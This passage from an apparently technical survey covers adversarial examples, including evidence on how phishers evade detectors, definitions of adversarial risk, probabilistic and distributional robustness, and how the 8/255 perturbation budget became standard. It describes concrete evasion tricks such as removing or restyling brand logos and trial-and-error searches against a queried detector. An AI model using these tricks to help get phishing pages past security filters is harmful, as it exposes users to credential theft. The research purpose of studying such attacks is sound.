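Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from scenarios. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

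This evidence may leave out successful gradient attacks. The company supplied pages about which its detector was uncertain, but a good gradient attack would make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so the page would never reach the experts. A public database of incidents would also miss attacks that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the slides for their conference talk, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

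In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by starting from known phishing pages. They collected pages that security companies, banks and internet providers had reported between July 2021 and July 2023, and kept 451,514, which imitated 270 brands. They gave seven detectors the same reference images of brands, then ran six on all these pages and the seventh, which depends on costly Google searches, on a sample of 4,190. All seven did worse than their designers had reported. Phishpedia, which compares the logo on a page with a list of known logos, caught 74% of pages that imitated brands on its list and 61% of all pages.

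Ji and colleagues then examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages exploited the way a detector works, for example by leaving out the login form it looked for. Others removed the logo or changed its colour. One replaced Facebook's lower-case logo with "FACEBOOK" in a different font. These changes are visible, but they work because the victim only has to believe the page is real and has no original beside it to compare.

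Phishpedia missed many pages because its reference list lacked the brands' newer logos, not because of an attacker's trick. When Ji and colleagues added those logos, its detection rate for the listed brands rose from 74% to 88%. In a separate test, they perturbed logos with the standard attack algorithms that researchers study, which seriously weakened the detectors that rely on logos. Phishers could have used such methods, but easier ones worked.

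A 2021 contest gave a rare look at how much effort evasion takes. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and that both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winners were the last, so the winners may have spent far more time working on their attack, even though it used fewer queries.

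Researchers rarely count that time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 3 of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection, where a message has to get past several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as repeated queries, and only a few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. The verdict takes time and draws on several layers, so a spammer cannot easily tell which one decided. Testing the bottom classifier alone would therefore tell researchers little about the spammer's chances.

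In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to compare the access attackers have with the access research assumes. Their anonymous 43-question survey covered, among other things, whether outsiders could reach a project's training data, inputs and model. The assumptions behind all six of the most studied attacks, including evasion with adversarial examples, held for some projects. But they found research "often too generous with the attacker". Projects generally either let people query the model and see its outputs or gave them no access at all, and black-box attacks often assumed more queries than would be practical.

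The survey measures opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so the sample may not represent the industry. They also mention an earlier survey that recorded real cases of evasion, so the fact that the search of the incident database found nothing doesn't mean evasion never happens. It is still unclear whether any attackers use the small, computed changes that the standard rules allow.

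Grosse and colleagues' complaint is almost the reverse of Gilmer and colleagues'. They think researchers assume attackers have too much knowledge and access, while Gilmer and colleagues think researchers allow attackers too little choice of input. A defence designed for an attacker who knows too much still works against one who knows less, though it may sacrifice accuracy for unneeded protection. But a defence that assumes the attacker will stay inside the ball may do nothing against a phisher who deletes the logo.

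Attackers could still exploit a model's errors without access to its gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes, keep whichever works best, and repeat. This search needs only some way to measure how well each change works. White-box attacks can therefore reveal errors that a patient attacker might also find by trial and error.

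Many published "real-world" attacks work, but nobody has an obvious reason to carry them out. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. For such cases, the review describes changes to the surrounding system that would have reduced the risk. Gilmer and colleagues had made similar suggestions, such as having a voice assistant notify its owner whenever it receives a command. The notification would expose a hidden command even if the speech model remained as easy to fool as before.

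## What counts as an error, and over which inputs it is averaged

A threat model must limit what an attacker may submit, define when a submission counts as an error, and specify how to combine the results for many inputs into one figure. The formula for adversarial risk implicitly makes the last two choices. It counts an error when the classifier's answer to the changed input differs from the true label of the original, and it averages over originals drawn at random.

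### Three definitions of an error

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′. Let h be the classifier (f in the earlier formulas) and c the labelling oracle, which gives every input its true label. The attack succeeds under

- prediction change if h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the classifier has changed its answer;
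- corrupted instance if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer is wrong for the original input;
- error region if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer is wrong for the input the classifier actually received.

The risk under each definition is the probability that, for a random x, the attack succeeds with some x′ within the budget. The attacker may leave x unchanged, so under the last two definitions the attack succeeds on any x that the classifier already gets wrong.

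The three risks can differ even when the input is a single number. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, with a true label of 1 if x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The classifier has learned a threshold of 0.6, so it is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6. The attacker may move x by up to 0.05.

| Starting point x | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.50 | No | No | Yes |
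| 0.50 to 0.55 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

If an attacker moves an input from 0.47 to 0.52, the true label becomes 1 but the classifier still outputs 0. Only the error-region definition counts this as an error, because the output is wrong for the new input but has not changed and still matches the original label. Prediction change, oddly, can count a correction as a successful attack. The classifier mislabels an input at 0.58, and an attacker who moves it to 0.61 succeeds under this definition even though the output is now correct.

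If the classifier instead uses the correct threshold of 0.5, an attacker can still change its prediction for inputs between 0.45 and 0.55, so the prediction-change risk is 0.10. The corrupted-instance risk is also 0.10, because the attacker can push those inputs across the true boundary, and the classifier correctly changes its answer. The error-region risk is 0 because the classifier is never wrong. Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that corrupted-instance risk can reach zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart.

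Corrupted-instance risk can also fail to distinguish good classifiers from worse ones. A classifier with a threshold of 0.55 misclassifies 5% of unmodified inputs, but its corrupted-instance risk is 0.10, the same as the perfect classifier's. Its error-region risk is 0.15.

Diochnos and colleagues show that the gap can be far larger in high dimensions. They study rules that answer "yes" only if every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the input bits are random, the true rule lists three of them, and the classifier has learned a list with those three and 97 others. The classifier almost always answers "no". Under the definition that requires changing the classifier's answer, the attacker must set about 50 bits to 1 on average. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the average is about 44 changes. Under the error-region definition, the attacker only has to make the true answer "yes" by setting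 the three bits that matter, which takes 1.5 changes on average.

The error-region definition is usually the right one for security. If a spammer edits a harmless email until it becomes an advertisement and the filter still passes it, the spammer has succeeded, but the other two definitions don't count this as a success.

### Why benchmarks use the corrupted instance

The definitions agree if the classifier is right about x and no permitted change alters the true label. The second condition alone ensures that every success under the corrupted-instance definition is a real error. The standard rules assume the second condition, but Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked images that no longer showed their original class.

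Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, observe that the usual measure of accuracy under attack relies on the corrupted-instance definition of error, while measures for single inputs usually rely on prediction change. Prediction change needs no labels, so a deployed system can compute a certificate for an unlabelled image. But a classifier that labels every image "cat" has a prediction-change risk of zero. The corrupted-instance definition needs one label per test image, which the test set supplies.

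Using the error region requires the true label of every x′ that the attack considers, so Wang and colleagues call it "typically not measurable". People can label the final images, but not every version an attack tries during its search.

Diochnos and colleagues accept that the other definitions may serve as approximations when the true labels are unavailable, but they want researchers to keep the definition separate from the method of estimating it. They also mention a stricter version, in which the answer must be wrong for both x and x′. In the threshold example, this version gives 0.15 for the flawed classifier and 0 for the perfect one. It seems closest to what people mean by fooling a model with a small change, but it also requires the unavailable true labels.

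### When the attacker picks the starting point

Whichever definition one chooses, adversarial risk leaves the choice of input to chance. If the attacker makes that choice too, the average over inputs becomes a second maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1[h(x+\delta)\ne y]\Big]\quad\longrightarrow\quad \max_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1[h(x+\delta)\ne y]$$

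The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The expression on the right equals 1 if at least one input has an error in its norm ball. This is the case for every image classifier with imperfect clean accuracy, so it is more useful to ask how many inputs the attacker has to try. With a robust accuracy of 74% and k independent random starting points, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.74ᵏ.

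| Starting points | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

A defender would need a robust accuracy of 99.5% to limit an attacker with ten starting points to a 5% chance of success, and 99.995% if the attacker had a thousand. The calculation is the same as for the test set attack, but it uses the error rate under attack instead of the clean error rate.

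Limiting the number of submissions doesn't necessarily help. An attacker with a copy of the model can attack all ten images in private and submit only one that works, so the defender sees a single input and none of the failed attempts.

The calculation assumes that the starting points are independent and that any of them would suit the attacker's purpose. Ten neighbouring frames of one film are nearly the same image, so they give far fewer than ten independent chances. An attacker who wants to harass someone with one particular photograph has a single starting point, and the 74% describes their prospects only before anyone knows which photograph it is.

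### Average distance or risk at a fixed budget

One can also measure the distance from each input to the nearest error and average the distances. Diochnos and colleagues call this average the classifier's robustness and use "risk" for the failure rate at a given budget. Robustness is the area above the curve that plots risk against budget, but the two measures can rank classifiers differently.

Suppose half of classifier A's inputs are already errors and the other half are at a distance of 20 from the nearest error. Every input of classifier B is at a distance of 9 from the nearest error. A has the larger average distance, 10 against 9, but an attacker with a budget of 8 succeeds on half of A's inputs and none of B's. With a budget of 10, the attacker succeeds on half of A's inputs and all of B's.

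The average suits an attacker who loses something with each unit of change but always changes the input enough to succeed, like the spammers in the older cost models. Risk at a fixed budget suits an attacker with a hard limit. Plotting the whole curve of risk against budget, as Biggio and Roli recommend, avoids having to choose one budget, but the curve still depends on the norm. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) shows that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve for linear classifiers, but can change its shape when the decision boundary is curved, even in two dimensions.

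Another way to fix the average is to take it only over the inputs closest to being misclassified. For the worst half of the inputs, classifier A's average distance is 0 and B's is 9. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) links one kind of robust training to conditional value-at-risk, a measure of this sort borrowed from finance.

### Robustness to most perturbations

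Several researchers have proposed giving up the worst case inside the ball. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that adversarial training sacrifices accuracy to protect against a few rare perturbations. In their definition, a classifier fails on an input only if it misclassifies more than a share ρ of the perturbations around it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf 1\big[\Pr_{\delta\sim r}[h(x+\delta)\neq y]>\rho\big]\Big]$$

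Here r is a probability distribution over perturbations, such as the uniform distribution over the norm ball. The "attacker" is a source of noise that draws one perturbation from r without using any information about the model.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans, used in hospitals whose machines add different noise. A network that makes no errors near 80% of scans, but often errs on the other 20% when noise is added, would misdiagnose many patients. They would prefer a network that is correct under 95% of random perturbations overall, even if an adversary could fool it on many more scans. They propose averaging the loss over random perturbations as a complement to adversarial risk.

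Robey and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, show how much the two kinds of robustness can differ. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | At least 99% of perturbations classified correctly | Accuracy under a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

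Their method gives the best result against random perturbations and loses almost no clean accuracy, but it has the lowest accuracy under attack. At least 87.8% of the test images count as robust at ρ = 0.01 even though PGD found an error in their norm ball.

The security objection to random sampling is that attackers choose their changes deliberately. In the linear model from the explanation of the panda, an attacker who moves each of the n pixel values by ε in the harmful direction shifts the sum by εmn. If the directions are random instead and the weights are equal in size, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is only εm√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the deliberate shift is about 55 times as large. The chance that random directions produce even a tenth of the deliberate shift is less than one in 50 million. Random sampling can therefore make a model look safe when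 anyone with its gradient could fool it immediately.

Even an attacker who guesses at random can guess many times. If 1% of the perturbations around an image cause errors, at least one of 100 independent guesses succeeds with probability 63%, and at least one of 500 with probability 99.3%.

Robey and colleagues also analyse two classes of data with Gaussian distributions. They prove that for any fixed ρ above zero, the extra error from requiring probabilistic robustness, compared with the best ordinary classifier, shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, but that at ρ = 0 it does not. They read this as evidence that worst-case training is too conservative. For security, it is evidence against relaxing the worst-case requirement, because in this model almost all the difficulty of stopping an attacker comes from the small share of perturbations that probabilistic robustness lets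 a designer ignore.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that the choice of ρ needs justification and that no finite sample can verify the property with certainty. One can only report that the share of errors is probably below the tolerance, which adds a second arbitrary number. They propose tower robustness, a measure based on a statistical hypothesis test. It may estimate the frequency of errors better, but an attacker still needs to find only one error.

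*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses a different weakness. Nobody knows the true distribution of perturbations, so its method learns a deliberately pessimistic one. With no limit on the pessimism, the learned distribution would put all its weight on the worst perturbation for each image, and the measure would reduce to adversarial risk. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) equates greater probabilistic robustness with greater "intrinsic security", but this holds only against an attacker who draws perturbations from the assumed distribution.

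### Between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, suspect that what people want lies somewhere in the middle. They use a single formula with an adjustable exponent q:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\,L(h(x+\delta),y)^q\big)^{1/q}\Big]$$

At q = 1, this is the average loss under perturbations drawn from the distribution μ. As q increases, larger losses get more weight, and in the limit this becomes the maximum loss. If μ is uniform over a norm ball, that limit is the ordinary adversarial loss.

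If the loss is 10 on a thousandth of the ball and 0.1 everywhere else, the formula gives 0.11 at q = 1, 0.33 at q = 2, 5.0 at q = 10 and 9.3 at q = 100, and it approaches 10 as q grows. A rare error that hardly affects the average therefore dominates the result when q is large.

The formula doesn't link q to a number of queries or hours of work, so it is hard to say which attacker a q of 10 describes, though it might be one who searches, but not very well. Robey and colleagues similarly complain that the value of q has no clear meaning for the classifier's robustness. Rice and colleagues worry that the worst case gives too much weight to regions with almost no volume. Goodfellow's reply about the volume of errors applies here too, since the fast gradient sign method goes straight to one point.

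Rice and colleagues' estimation method supports Goodfellow's side, because to measure anything well beyond the average loss, an evaluator has to start searching as an attacker would. Random samples seldom include the large losses that matter when q is high, so they use a sampling procedure that follows the gradient of the loss.

### Attackers who move the whole distribution

Distributional robustness keeps a worst case but changes what the attacker's budget limits. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the attacker replace the data distribution P₀ with any distribution P close to it. The defender wants to keep this quantity small:

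$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le b}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(h(x),y)\big]$$

The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability from place to place. The budget b therefore limits the attacker's average change, not the change to each input.

If the nearest errors to ten images lie at distances 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 8, 8, 9 and 9, an attacker who may change each image by at most 2 can cause four errors. An attacker who may change the images by at most 2 on average can divide a total of 20 among them, and can cause seven errors by leaving three images unchanged. A limit on the average also allows a few very large changes. With an average limit of 0.5, an attacker can replace 1% of the inputs with inputs at a distance of 50, far outside any small norm ball, if the rest are unchanged.

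This attacker doesn't sample at random, so the objection to probabilistic robustness does not apply. The average budget also allows at least as much change as a per-image limit of the same size, and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) accordingly describes the usual form of Wasserstein robustness as the stronger notion. But the defender's guarantee covers the average loss over all inputs. If an attacker replaces 1% of a system's inputs and every one gets through, the error rate rises by at most one percentage point, which the defender may find acceptable even though every attack succeeded. An attacker who finds one error and submits it until it makes up most of the traffic shifts the distribution a long way, probably beyond the budget.

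Sinha and colleagues don't solve this problem for every b. They replace the limit with a price γ per unit of cost, so that the attacker maximises the loss minus what the change costs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P_0}\Big[\sup_{z}\big\{L(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}\Big]$$

Here z₀ is an original labelled example, z is its replacement, and c measures the size of the change, usually as the squared distance. As in the early work on spam, the attacker is penalised more for larger changes. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, the attacker's problem has a single peak, which ordinary gradient steps find efficiently. The method can then certify an upper bound on the loss. But a high γ keeps the changes small, so the paper's guarantees are limited to "small to moderate" robustness. The method also needs networks built from smooth functions.

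The standard rules can be treated as a special case of an attack on the whole distribution. Pydi and Jog use W∞, a version of the Wasserstein distance that measures the furthest any probability has to move instead of the average. They prove that, under suitable mathematical conditions, the worst-case risk over all distributions within a W∞ distance of ε equals the usual adversarial risk. An attacker who perturbs images one by one is then as dangerous as one who reshapes the whole distribution. The conditions are needed because the set of points within ε of an error can be so irregular that it has no well-defined probability, which leaves the usual risk undefined, although this has no practical effect on real classifiers.

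### Rare errors that lie close to everything

All these measures would be easier to interpret if we knew how a classifier's ordinary error rate limits its robustness. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, answered this for an artificial problem. The inputs are points with 500 coordinates, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to say which sphere each point is on.

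A point's radius determines its true label, so researchers can measure the error region, which is rarely possible. The attack moved points only along their own sphere, which left the true label unchanged. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but the attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

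"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" puts the error rate in this experiment below 1 in 100 million. The original paper, "Adversarial Spheres", has the same first author but claims only 1 in 10 million, and 20 million correct answers support a bound of about 1 in 7 million at 95% confidence. Gilmer and colleagues also studied a simpler network that does fit the 1 in 100 million figure. They estimated its error rate from its parameters as 10⁻¹¹ or less, and it had adversarial examples too.

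The reason can be seen in the simpler network, which rotates the input, multiplies the square of each coordinate by a learned coefficient, adds up the results, and compares the total with 1. It is perfect only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1, and more than half fell outside that range. A random point's length is spread over all the coordinates, so coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker moves the point towards the axis with the worst coefficient, where the others no longer offset it.

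Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit for every possible classifier on this problem. If its accuracy on the inner sphere is p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}$$

where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10, and an error rate of 1 in 10 million allows 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance. The best way to keep errors away from other points is to gather them in a cap around one pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, and even a cap holding 1% of the surface reaches almost that far.

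Diochnos and colleagues proved a similar limit for random strings of n bits, where strings with unusually many ones correspond to the cap. The number of ones in a random string has a standard deviation of √n/2. The 1% of strings with the most ones begin about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so a typical string is about 1.17√n bit changes away from them. For 10,000 bits, a classifier with a 1% error rate therefore has an error within 117 changes of a typical input and within 234 changes of 99% of inputs.

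*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) traced these results to a common cause, concentration of measure. In a concentrated space, nearly all points are close to any set that holds half the probability. If we expand the set of a classifier's errors to include all points within a short distance, the expanded set soon holds half the probability, and a second short expansion takes in almost all the rest. The argument applies to any classifier on spheres, bell-shaped distributions, bit strings and many other spaces.

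If images were concentrated in this way, the only way to improve robustness would be to make fewer ordinary errors. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether images are this concentrated. Gilmer and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST by constructing a set that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but its errors lay at an average distance of only 1.3 from the digits. Geometry therefore does not explain most of that network's weakness, and adversarial training had already improved robustness on MNIST without reducing the test error.

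The theorems also allow a classifier with no errors to be robust. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect classifier for the two spheres. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. The method links points that are closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, so inner points form one dense cluster and outer points stay isolated. A small perturbation doesn't change which group a point belongs to. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

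### Errors that exist and errors that an attack can reach

The concentration theorems prove that nearby errors exist, but not that anyone can find them. Diochnos and colleagues note that their definitions assume an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the classifier, the data distribution and the true labels.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds this distinction into its definition of robustness. It defines φ(x) as the smallest change that takes an input x to the classifier's decision boundary by a permitted path. The vulnerable mass at budget δ is the share of inputs for which φ(x) ≤ δ. Since only the classifier's own boundary matters, this is a form of prediction-change risk. Unlike a norm, the measure of change can assign a larger value to going from one input to another than to going back. That would suit malware,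 where adding code is often easier than removing it.

A separate part of the theory describes whether a particular attack reaches the boundary using the information it gets along its path. A model can have a large vulnerable mass even if one attack finds little of it, as happens with gradient masking. Huang offers a mathematical framework but no new attack or defence, so an evaluator cannot use it to measure how much of the vulnerable mass a given attack has missed.

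## How perturbation budgets such as 8/255 were chosen

For small colour photographs, researchers nearly always set the perturbation budget, which is the radius of the L∞ ball, to 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. The paper that did most to establish 8/255 gives no reason for the number. In other papers, some researchers justify their budgets on the grounds that people would hardly notice the change, and others on the grounds that the picture would still show the same thing.

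### From one step to sixteen

The earliest argument, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is that an 8-bit image discards any information smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences below that size. The panda attack used a budget of one 1/255 step, which is at the edge of what this argument covers. The argument doesn't apply to a change of eight steps, because a change that large survives rounding.

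The same paper used much larger budgets on small images. On MNIST it let each pixel move by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly 64/255. A footnote justifies this on the grounds that MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate values that vary over a range of width 0.5, and that people can still read the altered digits. Taken literally, this argument would justify any budget below 0.5, because ink would still be darker than blank paper. On CIFAR-10 the paper used 0.1 and gave no reason. Its preprocessing left those images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so this 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range.

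Limiting the largest change to any pixel (L∞), rather than the L2 length of the whole change, makes it much harder for an attacker to redraw the image. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2019), which draw partly on work with the researcher David Warde-Farley, compare three changes to one image, all with an L2 length of 3.96. One changes the true class, a random one leaves it alone, and the third produces an image that belongs to no class. The slides describe 3.96 as small and add, "We typically use 7!" An L2 budget of 7 would let an attacker redraw a digit from MNIST. An L∞ budget of 0.25 allows the same length on MNIST's 784 pixels, since 0.25 × √784 = 7, but only if the attacker spreads the change evenly over every pixel. This is a decent reason to prefer L∞, but it doesn't single out a value of ε.

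Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked the Inception v3 network on 50,000 ImageNet images with budgets from 2 to 128 steps. The fast gradient sign method halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. At 128 steps accuracy was close to zero, but people couldn't recognise the images either. For the rest of the paper they stayed at 16 steps or below, because people see such changes as "a small noise (if perceived at all)" and the attacks still cause many errors.

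They offered the first reason as an observation and did not test it on viewers. The second reason makes sense for a study of attacks, which needs attacks that work, but it is not evidence that a real attacker would stop at 16.

The same three researchers then helped to run a contest at NIPS 2017, a large machine learning conference. The contest's final round included 107 defences and 91 untargeted attacks. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers picked the budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes this procedure but doesn't explain the choice of those four values. The final scores average over all the budgets and attacks, so they don't show how a defence performed at any one budget. The winning defence classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly overall, but only 11.8% under the attack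 that hurt it most.

Later papers treated the range as settled. *CAAD 2018* (2018), on a successor contest, gives limits of 4/255 to 16/255 and says these kept the distortions "visually imperceptible", a stronger claim than Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had made. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tested untargeted attacks at 16/255, which it described only as the "competition distortion bound", and doubled the budget to 32/255 for targeted attacks.

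### 0.3 and 8

Mądry and colleagues posted their paper in June 2017, a month after the organisers announced the contest. They trained their networks to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but give no reason for either number in the main text. They write that the set of permitted changes should capture perceptual similarity, call the L∞ ball a natural choice that others had recently studied, and name better measures of similarity as an important direction for future work.

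They do argue for an upper limit on the budget, because an attacker who can move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn all images into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then label them all correctly. They were responding to an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, a result that only a weak attack could produce.

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their trained networks at other budgets. Accuracy held up at or below the training budget, but on MNIST it dropped sharply soon after 0.3. The budget used in adversarial training therefore helps determine what the network learns, as well as how evaluators score it. Anyone who wanted a fair comparison with Mądry's networks had to use the same budgets, which may be part of the reason those budgets spread.

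### The DEEPSEC dispute

By early 2019 the convention was strong enough that researchers could be criticised for ignoring it. Ling and colleagues were about to present DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, at a leading security conference. They had tested CIFAR-10 models at L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, roughly three and six times 8/255, and had run some tests at up to 0.6.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google, objected on the project's GitHub page in *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful* (Carlini, 2019). He wrote that people often struggle to classify CIFAR-10 images perturbed by 0.1, and that 0.6 defeats the purpose of a budget, which is to keep the true class from changing. A DEEPSEC author replied that the literature had no uniform standard, that related papers used anything from 0 to 32 steps, and that Goodfellow's 2014 paper had used 0.1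 on CIFAR-10. The author added that the larger values were included only for comparison with 0.1.

Carlini answered that three recent papers used 8 steps, one used 4 for iterative attacks, one used about 2 or 3, and others covered a range, such as 2, 8 and 16. None relied on 16 or 32 alone. He dismissed the 2014 precedent because that paragraph discussed the linearity of networks and did not evaluate defences. The preprocessing weakens the precedent further, but neither side mentioned it. Raw CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, half that of the preprocessed ones, so if the preprocessing had only rescaled the images, 0.1 would correspond to about 0.05 on the raw scale, or 13 steps. Carlini asked twice more for a justification of 0.6, and the thread ends without one.

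In May, Carlini (2019) published a broader critique of the platform, *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*. He repeats the point about budgets and works out what 0.6 allows. A black pixel can rise to 0.6 and a white one can fall to 0.4, so every pixel can reach any value between 0.4 and 0.6. The attacker can therefore replace any image with a low-contrast copy of any other image. DEEPSEC nevertheless reported that attacks on MNIST succeeded less often at 0.6 than at 0.2. This is a hardness inversion, so the tests must have missed successful attacks.

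The case against 0.5 and above is a proof. The case against 0.1 is weaker because it rests on what other papers had done and on Carlini's impression that people find such images hard, for which he cited no measurements. His suggestion that DEEPSEC "pick a representative value" if it was going to test only one is advice about convention.

Carlini's better argument against DEEPSEC is about fairness. Mądry and colleagues trained their network for a budget of 8/255 and said so, but DEEPSEC tested it at about 25/255 and compared it with other models at that budget. Carlini objects that this violates the threat model of every defence that states one. He is right if the aim is to check what a paper claims. But keeping to the stated budget also lets a defence's designers choose how others judge it, and an attacker has no reason to respect their choice.

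### How the number became a rule

In *RobustBench* (2021), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues made the convention a rule of a public leaderboard. They set the L∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet, and added a separate L2 leaderboard with a budget of 0.5 for the smaller CIFAR images. They also criticized DEEPSEC for, among other things, using "excessively large perturbations".

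They justify the values by precedent, saying they rely on thresholds "established in the literature" and chosen so that the true label should stay the same for every image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues had written about perceptual similarity, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio about faint noise, so the argument about labels seems to have been applied to these particular numbers later. That argument also doesn't fully hold for 8/255, because people mislabel some images that attackers have changed within that budget.

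Fixing the budget made results comparable. The L∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10 had 63 entries when the paper appeared and 98 when Bunzel collected them in 2026. The top-ranked model is still Bartoldson and colleagues', at 73.71%. But a fixed budget also favors models built for that exact budget. Croce and colleagues mention one method that adapts the amount of robustness to each image instead of using a single radius, and they warn readers to consider such differences in aim. They also caution that a good score doesn't guarantee a model's safety in a real deployment.

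### What a budget of 8/255 permits

With a budget of 8/255, each colour value in an 8-bit image can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, so it has at most 17 possible values. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 colour values, so the ball around it contains up to 17^3072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits. Anyone who adopts this budget asserts that the same label is correct for all of these images.

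With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can brighten the darker side of an edge by 8 steps and darken the brighter side by 8, which erases any edge with a contrast of 16 steps or less. The attacker can also draw a new edge that faint on a plain background. This hardly matters in a photograph of a truck, but a diagnosis from a medical scan may depend on a faint shadow. The budget could let an attacker remove that shadow, and a classifier that kept its answer would then be wrong.

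The furthest points of the ball are its corners, where every value has moved by the full ε. Over n values, a corner lies at an L2 distance of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt n$$

from the original. For CIFAR-10 this is the 1.74 that an L2 certificate would need to cover the whole ball, about three and a half times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The fast gradient sign method lands on a corner unless some values are already too close to black or full brightness to move that far.

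| Images | L∞ budget | Values per image | L2 distance to a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
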